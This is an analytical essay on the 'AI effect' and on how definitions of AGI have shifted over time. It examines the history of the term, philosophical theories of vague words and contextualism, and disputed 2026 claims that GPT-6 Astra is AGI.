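# Shifting standards for AGI and the "AI effect": contextual change or moving the goalposts?

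## The AI effect, AGI and vague words

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as real intelligence once machines have it. Computers learned to play chess, read handwriting and translate between languages, and after each success many people decided that the task had never needed intelligence. People have a similar dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability, though they disagree about the exact definition. Critics accuse those who doubt that a machine has reached AGI of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after a machine has met it. The doubters tend to reply that they have learned something since, or that they never accepted the old standard.

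Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) opens with a thought experiment that puts the accusation simply. The article's writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, had asked a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence. It already has, the friend replied. Take today's systems back to 1995, and most people there would call their intelligence humanlike, maybe even superhuman. Béchard fills in what those people would see: software that converses fluently about science, builds a website in seconds, translates speech in real time and writes a usable will. Yet in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the achievement barely made the news. (In that test a judge exchanges text with an unseen human and an unseen machine and has to say which is which.)

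People in 1995 and people today could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine while applying the same standard. Nobody can run the survey in 1995, but suppose the friend is right about how it would come out. People today may have raised their standard, but they also know more about the machine. They have used it for months and seen where it fails, and they may have found that fluent conversation is weaker evidence of general ability than anyone in 1995 had reason to think. If people in 1995 could use the machine for a year, they might come round to today's verdict without changing their standard. The time traveller example is therefore not enough to show that the standard has changed.

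### Where the idea comes from

The term "AI effect" was in print by May 2002, when Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* used it for the "repeated moving of the conceptual goalposts". Its examples were ordinary software that read handwritten postcodes, dialled a number when the phone's owner spoke a name, and watched for fraud at nine of the top ten American credit-card companies. All of this had once counted as AI research, but after each piece worked, people decided it had never been AI.

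People noticed the AI effect before it had a name. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field first published in 1979 that drew on interviews with its founders, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new feat, such as playing good checkers, with "That's not thinking". She also described an institutional effect, which she called an "odd paradox". A successful program moves into whatever field has a use for it, and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. A discipline that gives away its successes this way will look like a failure however well it does, even if its critics are fair.

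The most quoted saying on the subject exists in two versions. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported it as a theorem of the computer scientist Larry Tesler: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Tesler's own *CV*, the actual wording, from around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, and it is close to harmless, since researchers in any field work on what remains unsolved. Tesler's version is about intelligence itself, and was not offered as a definition to adopt. Taken literally, it would be absurd, because no machine could ever qualify as intelligent and human beings would grow less intelligent each time a machine learned one of their skills. In the CV, Tesler attributes the thought to people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence,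 and who must therefore find another name for anything that a machine or an animal can do. Hofstadter has argued much the same, according to Scientific American: people downgrade a task to mere mechanism to preserve humanity's distinction.

Rodney Brooks, an AI researcher at MIT, attributed the effect to our understanding of how a machine succeeds, whereas McCorduck's critics react to the success itself. *Prospect* quotes Brooks as saying, "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," and he had told *Wired* that spring that people then dismiss it as just computation. When early programs succeeded, people already understood how, because programmers had written the rules by hand. Large neural networks learn from data, and nobody fully understands how they work. If Brooks is right about the cause, people should doubt these networks less than they doubted the old chess programs.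 It is not obvious that they do, although people do describe the networks as statistics, so perhaps a rough idea of the mechanism is enough for people to dismiss what they achieve.

Alan Turing had made Brooks's point half a century earlier. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in a section headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, he added, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence there. The report then describes a small experiment in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a human being who works out each move by following written rules. The judge may find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart.

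Philosophers read the 1948 remark in two ways. Some take it as a warning about prejudice, that our state of mind can keep us from judging fairly. Others take it as an analysis of the concept, on which the response of a suitable observer under suitable conditions is part of what it is to be intelligent, much as some philosophers say of colour or beauty. On the first reading, people who withdraw the word "intelligent" once they learn how a machine works, as in the AI effect, are probably making a mistake. On the second, whether this is a mistake depends on who counts as a suitable observer. Turing wanted the judge to be an average person with no expertise about machines, which would favour the newcomer from 1995 over the user who has learned all the system's tricks. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing anticipated McCorduck's chorus, describing people who grant that a machine could do all that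 and add, "but I wouldn't call it thinking".

Turing also expected language to change the other way. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, and called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll on how people use the words. He predicted in the same paper that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have altered so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction combines two different changes. People might start to say that machines think because they use "think" more loosely, without having learned anything about machines. Or they might keep the old meaning and discover that machines satisfy it. Turing did not say how much of each to expect.

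In a short essay for the website Edge, McCorduck suggested that something like this had happened. She wrote that people argued fiercely about whether machines can think through the sixties, seventies and even eighties, until the answer was "Of course", and that the central issue had been a "social, not scientific" definition of thinking. So the drift has not all been towards strictness. People may have come to use "thinking" more freely in ordinary speech while becoming more reluctant to credit machines with "real" intelligence. McCorduck, Tesler and Brooks were reporting impressions, not measurements, and as friends of the field they had some reason to remember the times critics retreated better than the times critics stayed consistent.

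### The label, the judgement and the threshold

The sayings conflate at least three things that can change separately: whether people call a technology "AI", whether they judge it intelligent, and where they set the threshold for AGI.

The term "artificial intelligence" goes in and out of favour for many reasons. According to Prospect, researchers began to drop it in the late 1980s and spoke instead of neural networks, agent technology or case-based reasoning. They did so partly to protect their reputation, since the field had promised too much and the name had become a liability. In this century the name helps sell products, and companies use it freely. Neither change is much evidence of whether anyone changed their mind about intelligence.

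It is also easy to call a machine AI without judging it intelligent. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* lists computers' victories at checkers, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy*, and suggests that we should marvel at how much these machines accomplish "without any genuine intelligence". Its reason is that their inner mechanisms seem nothing like human mental processes. One can reject that reason, but it is a claim about what intelligence requires, and a person could have held it before any machine won a game.

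Someone can grant that a machine is intelligent and still deny that it is AGI, because AGI sets a higher threshold. McCorduck did so in 2004. Asked whether AI programs really think, she answered no, if you insist that thinking can only take place inside the human cranium, and yes, if making difficult judgements and acting on them is thinking. She counted herself with those who say yes. Asked whether general-purpose machines as smart as humans existed, she said, "Not yet." The two answers are consistent. According to Scientific American, the concept of AGI emerged because people raise the bar each time a machine clears it. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the concept in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. That explanation may be partly true, but coining a new term for something more demanding differs from quietly tightening the definition of an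 old one, and only the tightening could make an earlier true statement look false.

### Tall people and general machines

"Intelligent" and "AGI" both look like vague words. Philosophers have studied how the boundaries of such words behave, but they wrote about heaps, heights and colours. Applying their work to AGI is an extrapolation, and it fits imperfectly in one respect.

A vague word has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. The usual example is "tall". A man of 220 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm is not, but a competent speaker will hesitate over a borderline case, a man of perhaps 180 cm, even after measuring him to the millimetre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, last revised in 2025) also lists "bald", "heap", "old" and "blue".

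Vague words seem to tolerate small differences. If a man is tall, a man one millimetre shorter seems to be tall too. But applying that principle 700 times, starting with a man of 220 cm, leads to the plainly false conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek *soros*, a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, and the classic version adds or removes grains of wheat. Most theorists think that some premise fails, but they disagree about how. One school holds that "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. A more common view is that there is no fact of the matter about whether a borderline man is tall.

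The argument works equally well in the other direction, which is the interesting one for AI. A chatbot from 1995 was certainly not AGI, but it could have a long line of successors, each very slightly better than the one before. If a very slight improvement can never turn a system that is not AGI into one that is, then no successor ever qualifies, not even one that surpasses every human being at everything. Someone who follows the field release by release, and asks each time only whether the latest update made the difference, could reach that conclusion without any prejudice against machines. The observer from 1995 compares only the first and last systems.

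Clear cases let us check arguments about vague words. A clear case is something that a word must apply to, or must not apply to, under every permissible standard. A man of 220 cm is tall by any standard people use for adults, so an argument that concludes otherwise contains a mistake, even if we cannot find it. A pocket calculator is presumably a clear case of something that is not AGI. A machine that could do everything any person can do, at least as well, looks like a clear case of AGI. Speakers have some freedom to choose where to draw the line between the two, but much less freedom to draw it beyond the second machine.

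Suppose that Sam is 188 cm. A tailor says that Sam is tall, and a basketball coach looking for a centre says that Sam is not. They need not disagree. Both use "tall" with the same standing meaning, the fixed linguistic rule which, together with a context, determines what the word says or applies to. Here the rule is roughly "exceeds the relevant standard of height". The standard is where the line lies on a given occasion, perhaps around 183 cm for the tailor and 205 cm for the coach. The word's extension, the set of things it applies to, is therefore smaller when the coach uses it. The content of each remark, what the sentence says on that occasion, is true. "Bank", by contrast, has two standing meanings, one for rivers and one for money. A quarrel over whether someone works at a bank could rest on that ambiguity, without any shift of standard.

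The comparison with "tall" is imperfect because height is a single quantity. The sorites paradox needs an ordering along one dimension that decides whether the word applies, but some vague words depend on several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so that neither is simply redder. Similarly, one AI system may be better at mathematics and another at steering a robot around a kitchen, and neither is clearly nearer to AGI. People can therefore demand more of each ability before calling a system AGI, just as they can require more height for "tall", but they can also change which abilities count. The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", allows both changes, because "highly" and "most" are vague in degree and "economically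 valuable" determines which abilities count.

### Five explanations

Five competing explanations could account for why the person in 1995 would call a machine intelligent and the person today, looking at the same machine, would not. Different explanations may be right for different people.

- There may have been a contextual shift. The word kept its standing meaning and the line moved with the situation, as it did between the tailor and the coach. Both people may then have spoken truly.
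- An old ambiguity may have come to light. In the 1960s, American Heritage (2001) recalls, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon was already promising machines capable of "any work that a man can do", while other people would have settled for a chess champion. As long as machines could do neither, nobody had to notice the difference. On this explanation no individual moved anything.
- People may have learned that a proxy was poor. A proxy is a test or achievement that serves as evidence of general intelligence, as distinct from general intelligence itself. If a machine can win at chess and do nothing else, then winning at chess was worse evidence than it seemed, and the correction is a discovery about chess.
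- Somebody may have openly redefined the word, announcing a new definition and giving reasons for it. Whether the new definition is better is a fair question, but claims that people made under the old one still have to answer to the old one.
- Or the change may be an ad hoc revision, one that people make only to escape an unwelcome result. This is the charge that "moving the goalposts" usually carries, and it is what Tesler had in mind: the machine succeeds, the success is unwelcome, and the definition of intelligence gives way.

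## How standards for AGI have changed, and who changed them

One of those five explanations is that nobody's standard changed. People meant different things by AGI from the start, and the public heard from one group first and another later. Suppose a newspaper asks a tailor whether Sam is tall and, a year later, asks a basketball coach. Readers will think the standard for "tall" has risen, though neither the tailor nor the coach has changed their mind. We have to follow the same people over time to distinguish a changed standard from a change of speakers, and the record on AGI is long enough to do that for a handful of people.

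### From Gubrud to the OpenAI charter

People invented the term AGI twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on new technology and international security, but almost nobody noticed. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, a group of researchers began looking for a book title in 2001. They considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence", then settled on AGI in 2002 after Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested it by email. Around 2005 Gubrud pointed out his earlier use in an online discussion, and Legg remembers the group asking, roughly, who he was.

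Ben Goertzel, one of the group, used the term for systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems new to them. The wording comes from *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's short history of such definitions on jasmi.news. Gubrud set a higher threshold for performance, since Goertzel did not require a machine to equal a human being at anything in particular, but a lower one for inner organisation, since he did not require self-understanding. Although the two definitions differ, Goertzel could not have been revising Gubrud's, because the group had never heard of it.

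Legg, by contrast, did change position. Later in that decade, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out self-understanding, because a machine might succeed without the mental processes that humans use. Their formula adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment has the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. The weights also depend on the choice of machine, because the shortest program may be longer on one machine than on another. No score on the resulting scale amounts to AGI. By 2023, according to jasmi.news, Legg had adopted human-level performance as the benchmark for AGI, on the grounds that a human being is the most natural "reference machine"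 for measuring how complex a task is. This introduced a threshold, since the earlier measure had none to raise or lower.

Meanwhile, common definitions of AGI stopped requiring physical abilities. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would grease a car and have a fight as well as read Shakespeare. The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

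If Mitchell is right, this is close to the reverse of the AI effect, since people stopped requiring an ability because machines lacked it. Both changes can look self-serving, though the AI effect benefits sceptics while this one benefits the people building AI. But Mitchell was describing how a whole field changed, and named nobody who once required a machine to make coffee and later dropped the requirement. The standard could have shifted partly because people who worked on language took over the discussion from people who worked on robots.

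The standard in OpenAI's 2018 charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, again came from people who had not set the earlier ones. It resembles a proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" and measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The charter is stricter on quality, because it requires machines to outperform people. But it does not require self-understanding, as Goertzel did, so a machine without any insight into itself could meet it.

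### Levels, scores and softer wordings

OpenAI has since described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", a description Sun calls particularly weak. Altman's wording replaces the charter's "outperform" with "at human level" and its "most" with "many". This is the most likely case in the record of one organisation lowering its standard, but OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, and Altman may have been describing AGI loosely without meaning to replace the definition.

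Altman has also grown less willing to use the term. According to Scientific American, in 2024 Altman no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubted that two people would agree on the month or even the year it arrived. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though also "sort of" here, or close. Deciding that the term is too unclear to use does not make it easier or harder for a machine to qualify as AGI.

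In 2023, "Levels of AGI", a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. The grid classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and by six levels of performance: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human, and a Competent one reaches at least the median of skilled adults. The researchers placed ChatGPT and similar models at "Emerging AGI", and suggested that most people's idea of AGI corresponds to "Competent AGI", which no system had reached. A reader in 2023 could therefore cite the paper both for the claim that ChatGPT was an emerging form of AGI and for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. The published levels make it easy to see when someone who had required Competent performance later requires Expert. Changes in which tasks are used, or in how many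 a system must perform to count as general, are harder to see because the researchers specified neither.

The 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors comes closest to a fixed standard. It requires a machine to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of human testing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises the definition as covering ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage, hearing and speed. The AGI score is the plain average of the ten ability scores. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

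Both scores use the same standard, so the 31-point gain reflects improvement in the systems. Because the score is an average, a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90%, yet it might be unable to remember what it learned the day before. The psychometric standard is lower than the one in OpenAI's charter in one way, since it requires a system to match one educated adult, while the charter requires it to outperform humans at most paid work. It is higher in another way, since it requires every human ability it tests, and a system may not need all of them to do most paid work.

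Surveys of this history disagree about which way the standards have moved. Sun concludes that definitions have gradually shifted towards what is measurable, practical and achievable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), finds that many people have come to equate generality with superhuman intelligence, and quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that people now often mean superintelligence when they say AGI. Both can be right, because the standard has several dimensions. The requirements for self-understanding and a body have disappeared, at least in the definitions that companies use, while the required level of performance has risen from solving "a variety of complex problems" to outperforming humans. Someone who accuses others of moving the goalposts should therefore say which dimension they mean.

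### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal opinion OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) takes its title from his closing words. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

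Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that such models run on. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the research conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which found that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI, specified a test for it or said how much evidence a claim would need. No test is generally accepted, so the Society compared Astra with the tests and frameworks researchers have proposed since 1950.

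For two of the oldest tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could enter only results from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot explain. Other proposals, such as the coffee test and the Robot Student Test, require a body or a long stay among people. The Society also included ten varied tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

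The newer evidence is plentiful but uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. However, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra also did very well on the unfamiliar puzzle worlds of ARC-AGI-3, whose makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other dimensions that researchers have proposed, so the comparison is incomplete.

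The Society also asked which system deserves the credit. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If one system finds a proof and another fills out a tax return, the company can do both, but no single system has shown the breadth that AGI requires.

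A standard for AGI can also depend on a required success rate that headlines leave out. According to Huxiu, Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but only about 70 minutes if it is 80%. Two people could therefore accept the same definition of AGI and the same measurements, yet reach different verdicts because one requires a higher success rate.

### The same people, earlier and later

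Brockman seems to have kept much the same standard through 2026. In an April interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", which implies that they had not got there. In an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis, he talks about any intellectual task that people do with a computer. In September, he said that computer use could mark the start of the AGI era, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI had built a better model between the two statements, which is enough to explain why his verdict changed. Astra's score on OSWorld leaves it uncertain whether the model meets a standard of *any* intellectual task.

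Brockman did describe one change of mind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's founders had expected a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". They were wrong about how much people would agree, but they could still have kept the same standard for AGI. In the same interview, Brockman guessed that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. Taken literally, this is a claim about public opinion that a survey could check, though Turing thought it absurd to use a survey to settle whether machines can think.

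Huang's two statements are harder to reconcile. In March, Fortune (2026) reported, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that Huang pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI existed in March, Astra cannot have brought it in September, unless Huang had raised the standard in between. But the March standard was Fridman's, and people often accept an interviewer's definition during a conversation without adopting it. Huang gave no standard in September, so we can't tell whether his had changed. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune's September coverage (2026). Nvidia does profit from such claims,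 which doesn't make them false but is a reason to want a stated test.

Marcus faces a similar charge from the other side. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, notes that Marcus helped to develop the psychometric definition of 2025 but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester counts this as moving the goalposts outward. However, Marcus and Brundage published their tasks at the end of 2024, before the psychometric definition appeared. Marcus had two standards on record and may have found it convenient to cite the harder one, but he did not invent it to escape Astra's results.

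It is less clear whether Goertzel's standard has changed. After trying Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. The definition from the 2000s did not mention creativity, but it did require machines to learn to solve new problems. Perhaps that is what Goertzel meant by a spark, in which case the standard has not changed. Agüera y Arcas's standard has clearly not changed. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In 2026 Agüera y Arcas still dated AGI to the moment when machines acquired language.

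Few of these people clearly changed their threshold for AGI, and those who may have did not all move in the direction the AI effect predicts. They are a small and unrepresentative sample. Reporters quote them because they are prominent, and several make money from AI or have built a reputation on doubting it. Ordinary users may have changed their standards much more, but they leave no dated record of their definitions.

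### Arguing without anybody moving

People would have started arguing about whether AGI is here even if none of them had changed their standard. In a June 2026 thread, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away but an ambiguous one nearby. To extend his comparison, imagine passengers driving there from New York. They can travel for days without asking whether "the Bay Area" means San Francisco or San Jose, because the two cities are about 50 miles apart and nearly 3,000 miles away. Near San Jose, the question starts to matter. One passenger says they have arrived and another says they have an hour to go, though both may mean the same thing by "the Bay Area" as they did in New York.

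Irving's thread linked to a longer argument by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points rather than a single one. She argues that the term was useful when every AI system was narrow, able to spot fraud or read postcodes and nothing else, because it pointed towards the cloud. Today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions but falling well short of others'. Toner lists serious people who claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived. A group of academics made such a case in *Nature* in February 2026, while other serious people still thought AGI was a decade or more away.

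Toner's argument also depends on how AI has progressed. AI systems' abilities are jagged, far above human level at some things and below it at others, so a machine may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Google DeepMind, for instance, has used "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A jagged machine could meet the first definition long before the second. If machines had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between definitions would hardly have mattered. Toner would retire the term "AGI" and name particular milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and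 chips.

Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the dispute. It argues that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really crossed the threshold, so the dispute itself shows that Astra is not AGI. This argument works only if "AGI" means a clear case, a machine that meets everyone's definition at once, which is a possible but very strict standard. On Toner's account, we should expect disputes while machines are inside the cloud.

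Irving and Toner explain well why people whose standards never changed would come to disagree, but not why OpenAI's wording softened or why the coffee test disappeared. The comparison with the Bay Area also makes AGI seem a little better defined than it is. The passengers could settle their argument by consulting the usual list of nine counties, but there are several lists of criteria for AGI, and a speaker can choose among them after seeing what AI systems can do.

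In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which appeared in June, Aguilera Briones (2026) tried to show how much depends on that choice. The paper presents DAF-AGI, a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It sorts definitions into five families by what they count as the achievement, adds a sixth position that rejects any threshold, and applies all six to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

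| What counts as the achievement | Main example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Everyday claims that AI beats the average person | Can pass, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labour | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Place on a grid of abilities | DeepMind's levels | Does not pass: "Emerging", below "Competent" |
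| Full psychological profile | The 2025 psychometric definition | Does not pass: the profile is too uneven |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Does not pass |
| Nothing, because no single threshold is wanted | Critics who think the term carries contested values | No yes-or-no answer |

The claim holds under one of the five families of definitions, and Aguilera Briones explains how it can still sound convincing. It uses the psychometric definition's phrase "well-educated adult", which there means parity across the whole range of abilities, but counts only selected tasks. Aguilera Briones also rated each family on five criteria, and the performance family did worst, with the lowest mark on four of them, partly because a claimant can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the results are in. A speaker could thus go from "not yet" to "AGI is here" by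 switching families, without a new machine or a revised definition.

The framework provides stronger evidence about definitions than about machines. Aguilera Briones chose and sorted the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and says that independent raters still need to repeat the work. A second way of sorting the definitions gave a similar split, but Aguilera Briones devised that one too. The results about machines rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. Systems have since become far better at the ARC puzzles, so at least the entry for learning efficiency may be out of date. The gap between the families of definitions would remain after such updates as long as machines' abilities stay uneven.

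A defender of the claim can answer that people who use the strict families of definitions are the ones moving the goalposts. The defender can ask why a system that already does most of the work educated adults do for a living should also need an adult's long-term memory or skill at contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as a reason to prefer one definition over another, which people should give openly while disclosing their own interest in the verdict. Brockman and Huang did not say which definition they preferred.

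## Contextualism: how a boundary can move while the meaning stays

Keeping to one definition would not settle every dispute about AGI. Someone who adopts Google DeepMind's wording, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", still has to decide how many tasks count as "most", and may decide differently on different days. Contextualists about vagueness think that both decisions can be correct, because they regard vagueness as a kind of context sensitivity. In their view, a vague word's extension, the set of things it applies to, shifts with the conversation or the speaker's state of mind, while its standing meaning, the rule people learn when they learn the word, stays the same.

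The tailor and the coach gave different answers about Sam because they were comparing Sam with different groups of people. One can accept that "tall" depends on context in this way without being a contextualist, because this dependence is distinct from vagueness, as Åkerman (2012) explains in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*. The phrase "tall relative to the class of professional American basketball players in 2010" fixes the group but is still vague, because nobody can name the height at which it starts to apply. We could also invent a word, "tall*", for anyone above the exact average height of whichever group we are discussing. Its extension would change from group to group, but it would always have a sharp boundary.

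So contextualists need a further kind of context sensitivity, one that remains after everyone has agreed on the comparison. For example, people might agree to compare machines with well-educated adults on a fixed list of tasks, and the boundary for AGI might still move.

### Open texture

The boundary can move only if the word's meaning does not fully fix it. Stewart Shapiro, one of the main contextualists, says that vague words have open texture, which means that their meaning and the facts about a thing do not always settle whether they apply. Anyone who called Sultan Kösen, the world's tallest man when Åkerman was writing, "not tall" would be misusing the word or getting a fact wrong. But a speaker can call a man of 180 cm "tall" or "not tall" without making either mistake.

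People use this freedom all the time. In an example from Kyburg and Morreau (2000), a farmer says that the fat pigs are going to market, without having decided which pigs to send. A hearer who understands this doesn't need to ask how fat a pig has to be, and can accept the remark by agreeing to call the roundest pigs "the fat pigs".

Even among borderline cases, though, a speaker's verdicts must be consistent. "Anyone taller than a tall man is tall" is true wherever the speaker draws the line. The counterpart for AGI would be that if one system is AGI, any system at least as good in every relevant respect is AGI too. This constrains talk about AGI less than talk about height, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that often neither of two systems is at least as good as the other in every respect.

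### The conversational scoreboard

Contextualists disagree about what moves the boundary. Several start from David Lewis's comparison of conversation to baseball in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). In baseball, the score at any moment determines what counts as correct play. Lewis counts the strikes, balls and outs as part of the score, as well as the runs. He says a conversation has a score too, which includes what the speakers take for granted and how precisely they are speaking. This score determines which remarks are acceptable.

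Unlike the score in baseball, the score in a conversation tends to change so that whatever people say becomes acceptable, as long as nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and the walk does not turn three balls into four. But if you say "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standards of precision fall if they were too strict to allow it, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable as well.

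Lewis was not quite a contextualist in the sense at issue here. He thought there are many reasonable places to draw the line between bald and not bald, and that we treat a sentence as true if it is true for enough of them. Context determines how many are enough. As Åkerman points out, the extension of "bald" stays fixed on this account, and context changes only whether the sentence is acceptable.

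Scott Soames and Shapiro went further and held that a conversation can change the extension of a vague word. On their view, when competent speakers agree about a borderline case, their agreement makes the judgement true. Suppose that Fred is a borderline case and the people talking about him agree that he is tall. Fred is then tall, and so is anyone taller. So is Floyd, who is slightly shorter but close enough in height, although nobody has mentioned him. If somebody had said earlier that Floyd was not tall, that remark is removed from the conversational score. (Shapiro's version may only remove remarks, without adding new ones about people like Floyd.)

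If an AI company's model is a borderline case of AGI, and someone in a company meeting says "We have AGI now" without anyone objecting, the model counts as AGI for the rest of the meeting. So does a rival's model that is about as good. A journalist who was not in the room is using a different standard, and can correctly write that evening that nobody has built AGI.

### The speaker's state of mind

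Diana Raffman developed a psychological version of contextualism, in which the relevant context is in the speaker's mind. Kennedy (2006), in *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity*, explains that Raffman began by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. When we categorise, we compare one thing with a standard or a typical example to decide, say, whether it is red. When we discriminate, we compare two things with each other to decide whether they are the same. If people see two almost identical patches side by side, they put both in the same category. But if they go through a long series from red to orange, one patch at a time, they have to stop saying "red" somewhere. Raffman wanted to explain how they can stop without ever treating two neighbouring patches differently.

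The explanation is that the speaker's mental state changes at the switch, much as a drawing that looked like a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. The new category then also covers patches that the speaker called red a moment ago. Kennedy illustrates this with a hundred colour chips and a speaker who switches after chip 46. Chip 46 is red until the switch, but afterwards neither it nor chip 47 is red, so "red" never applies to only one of the two.

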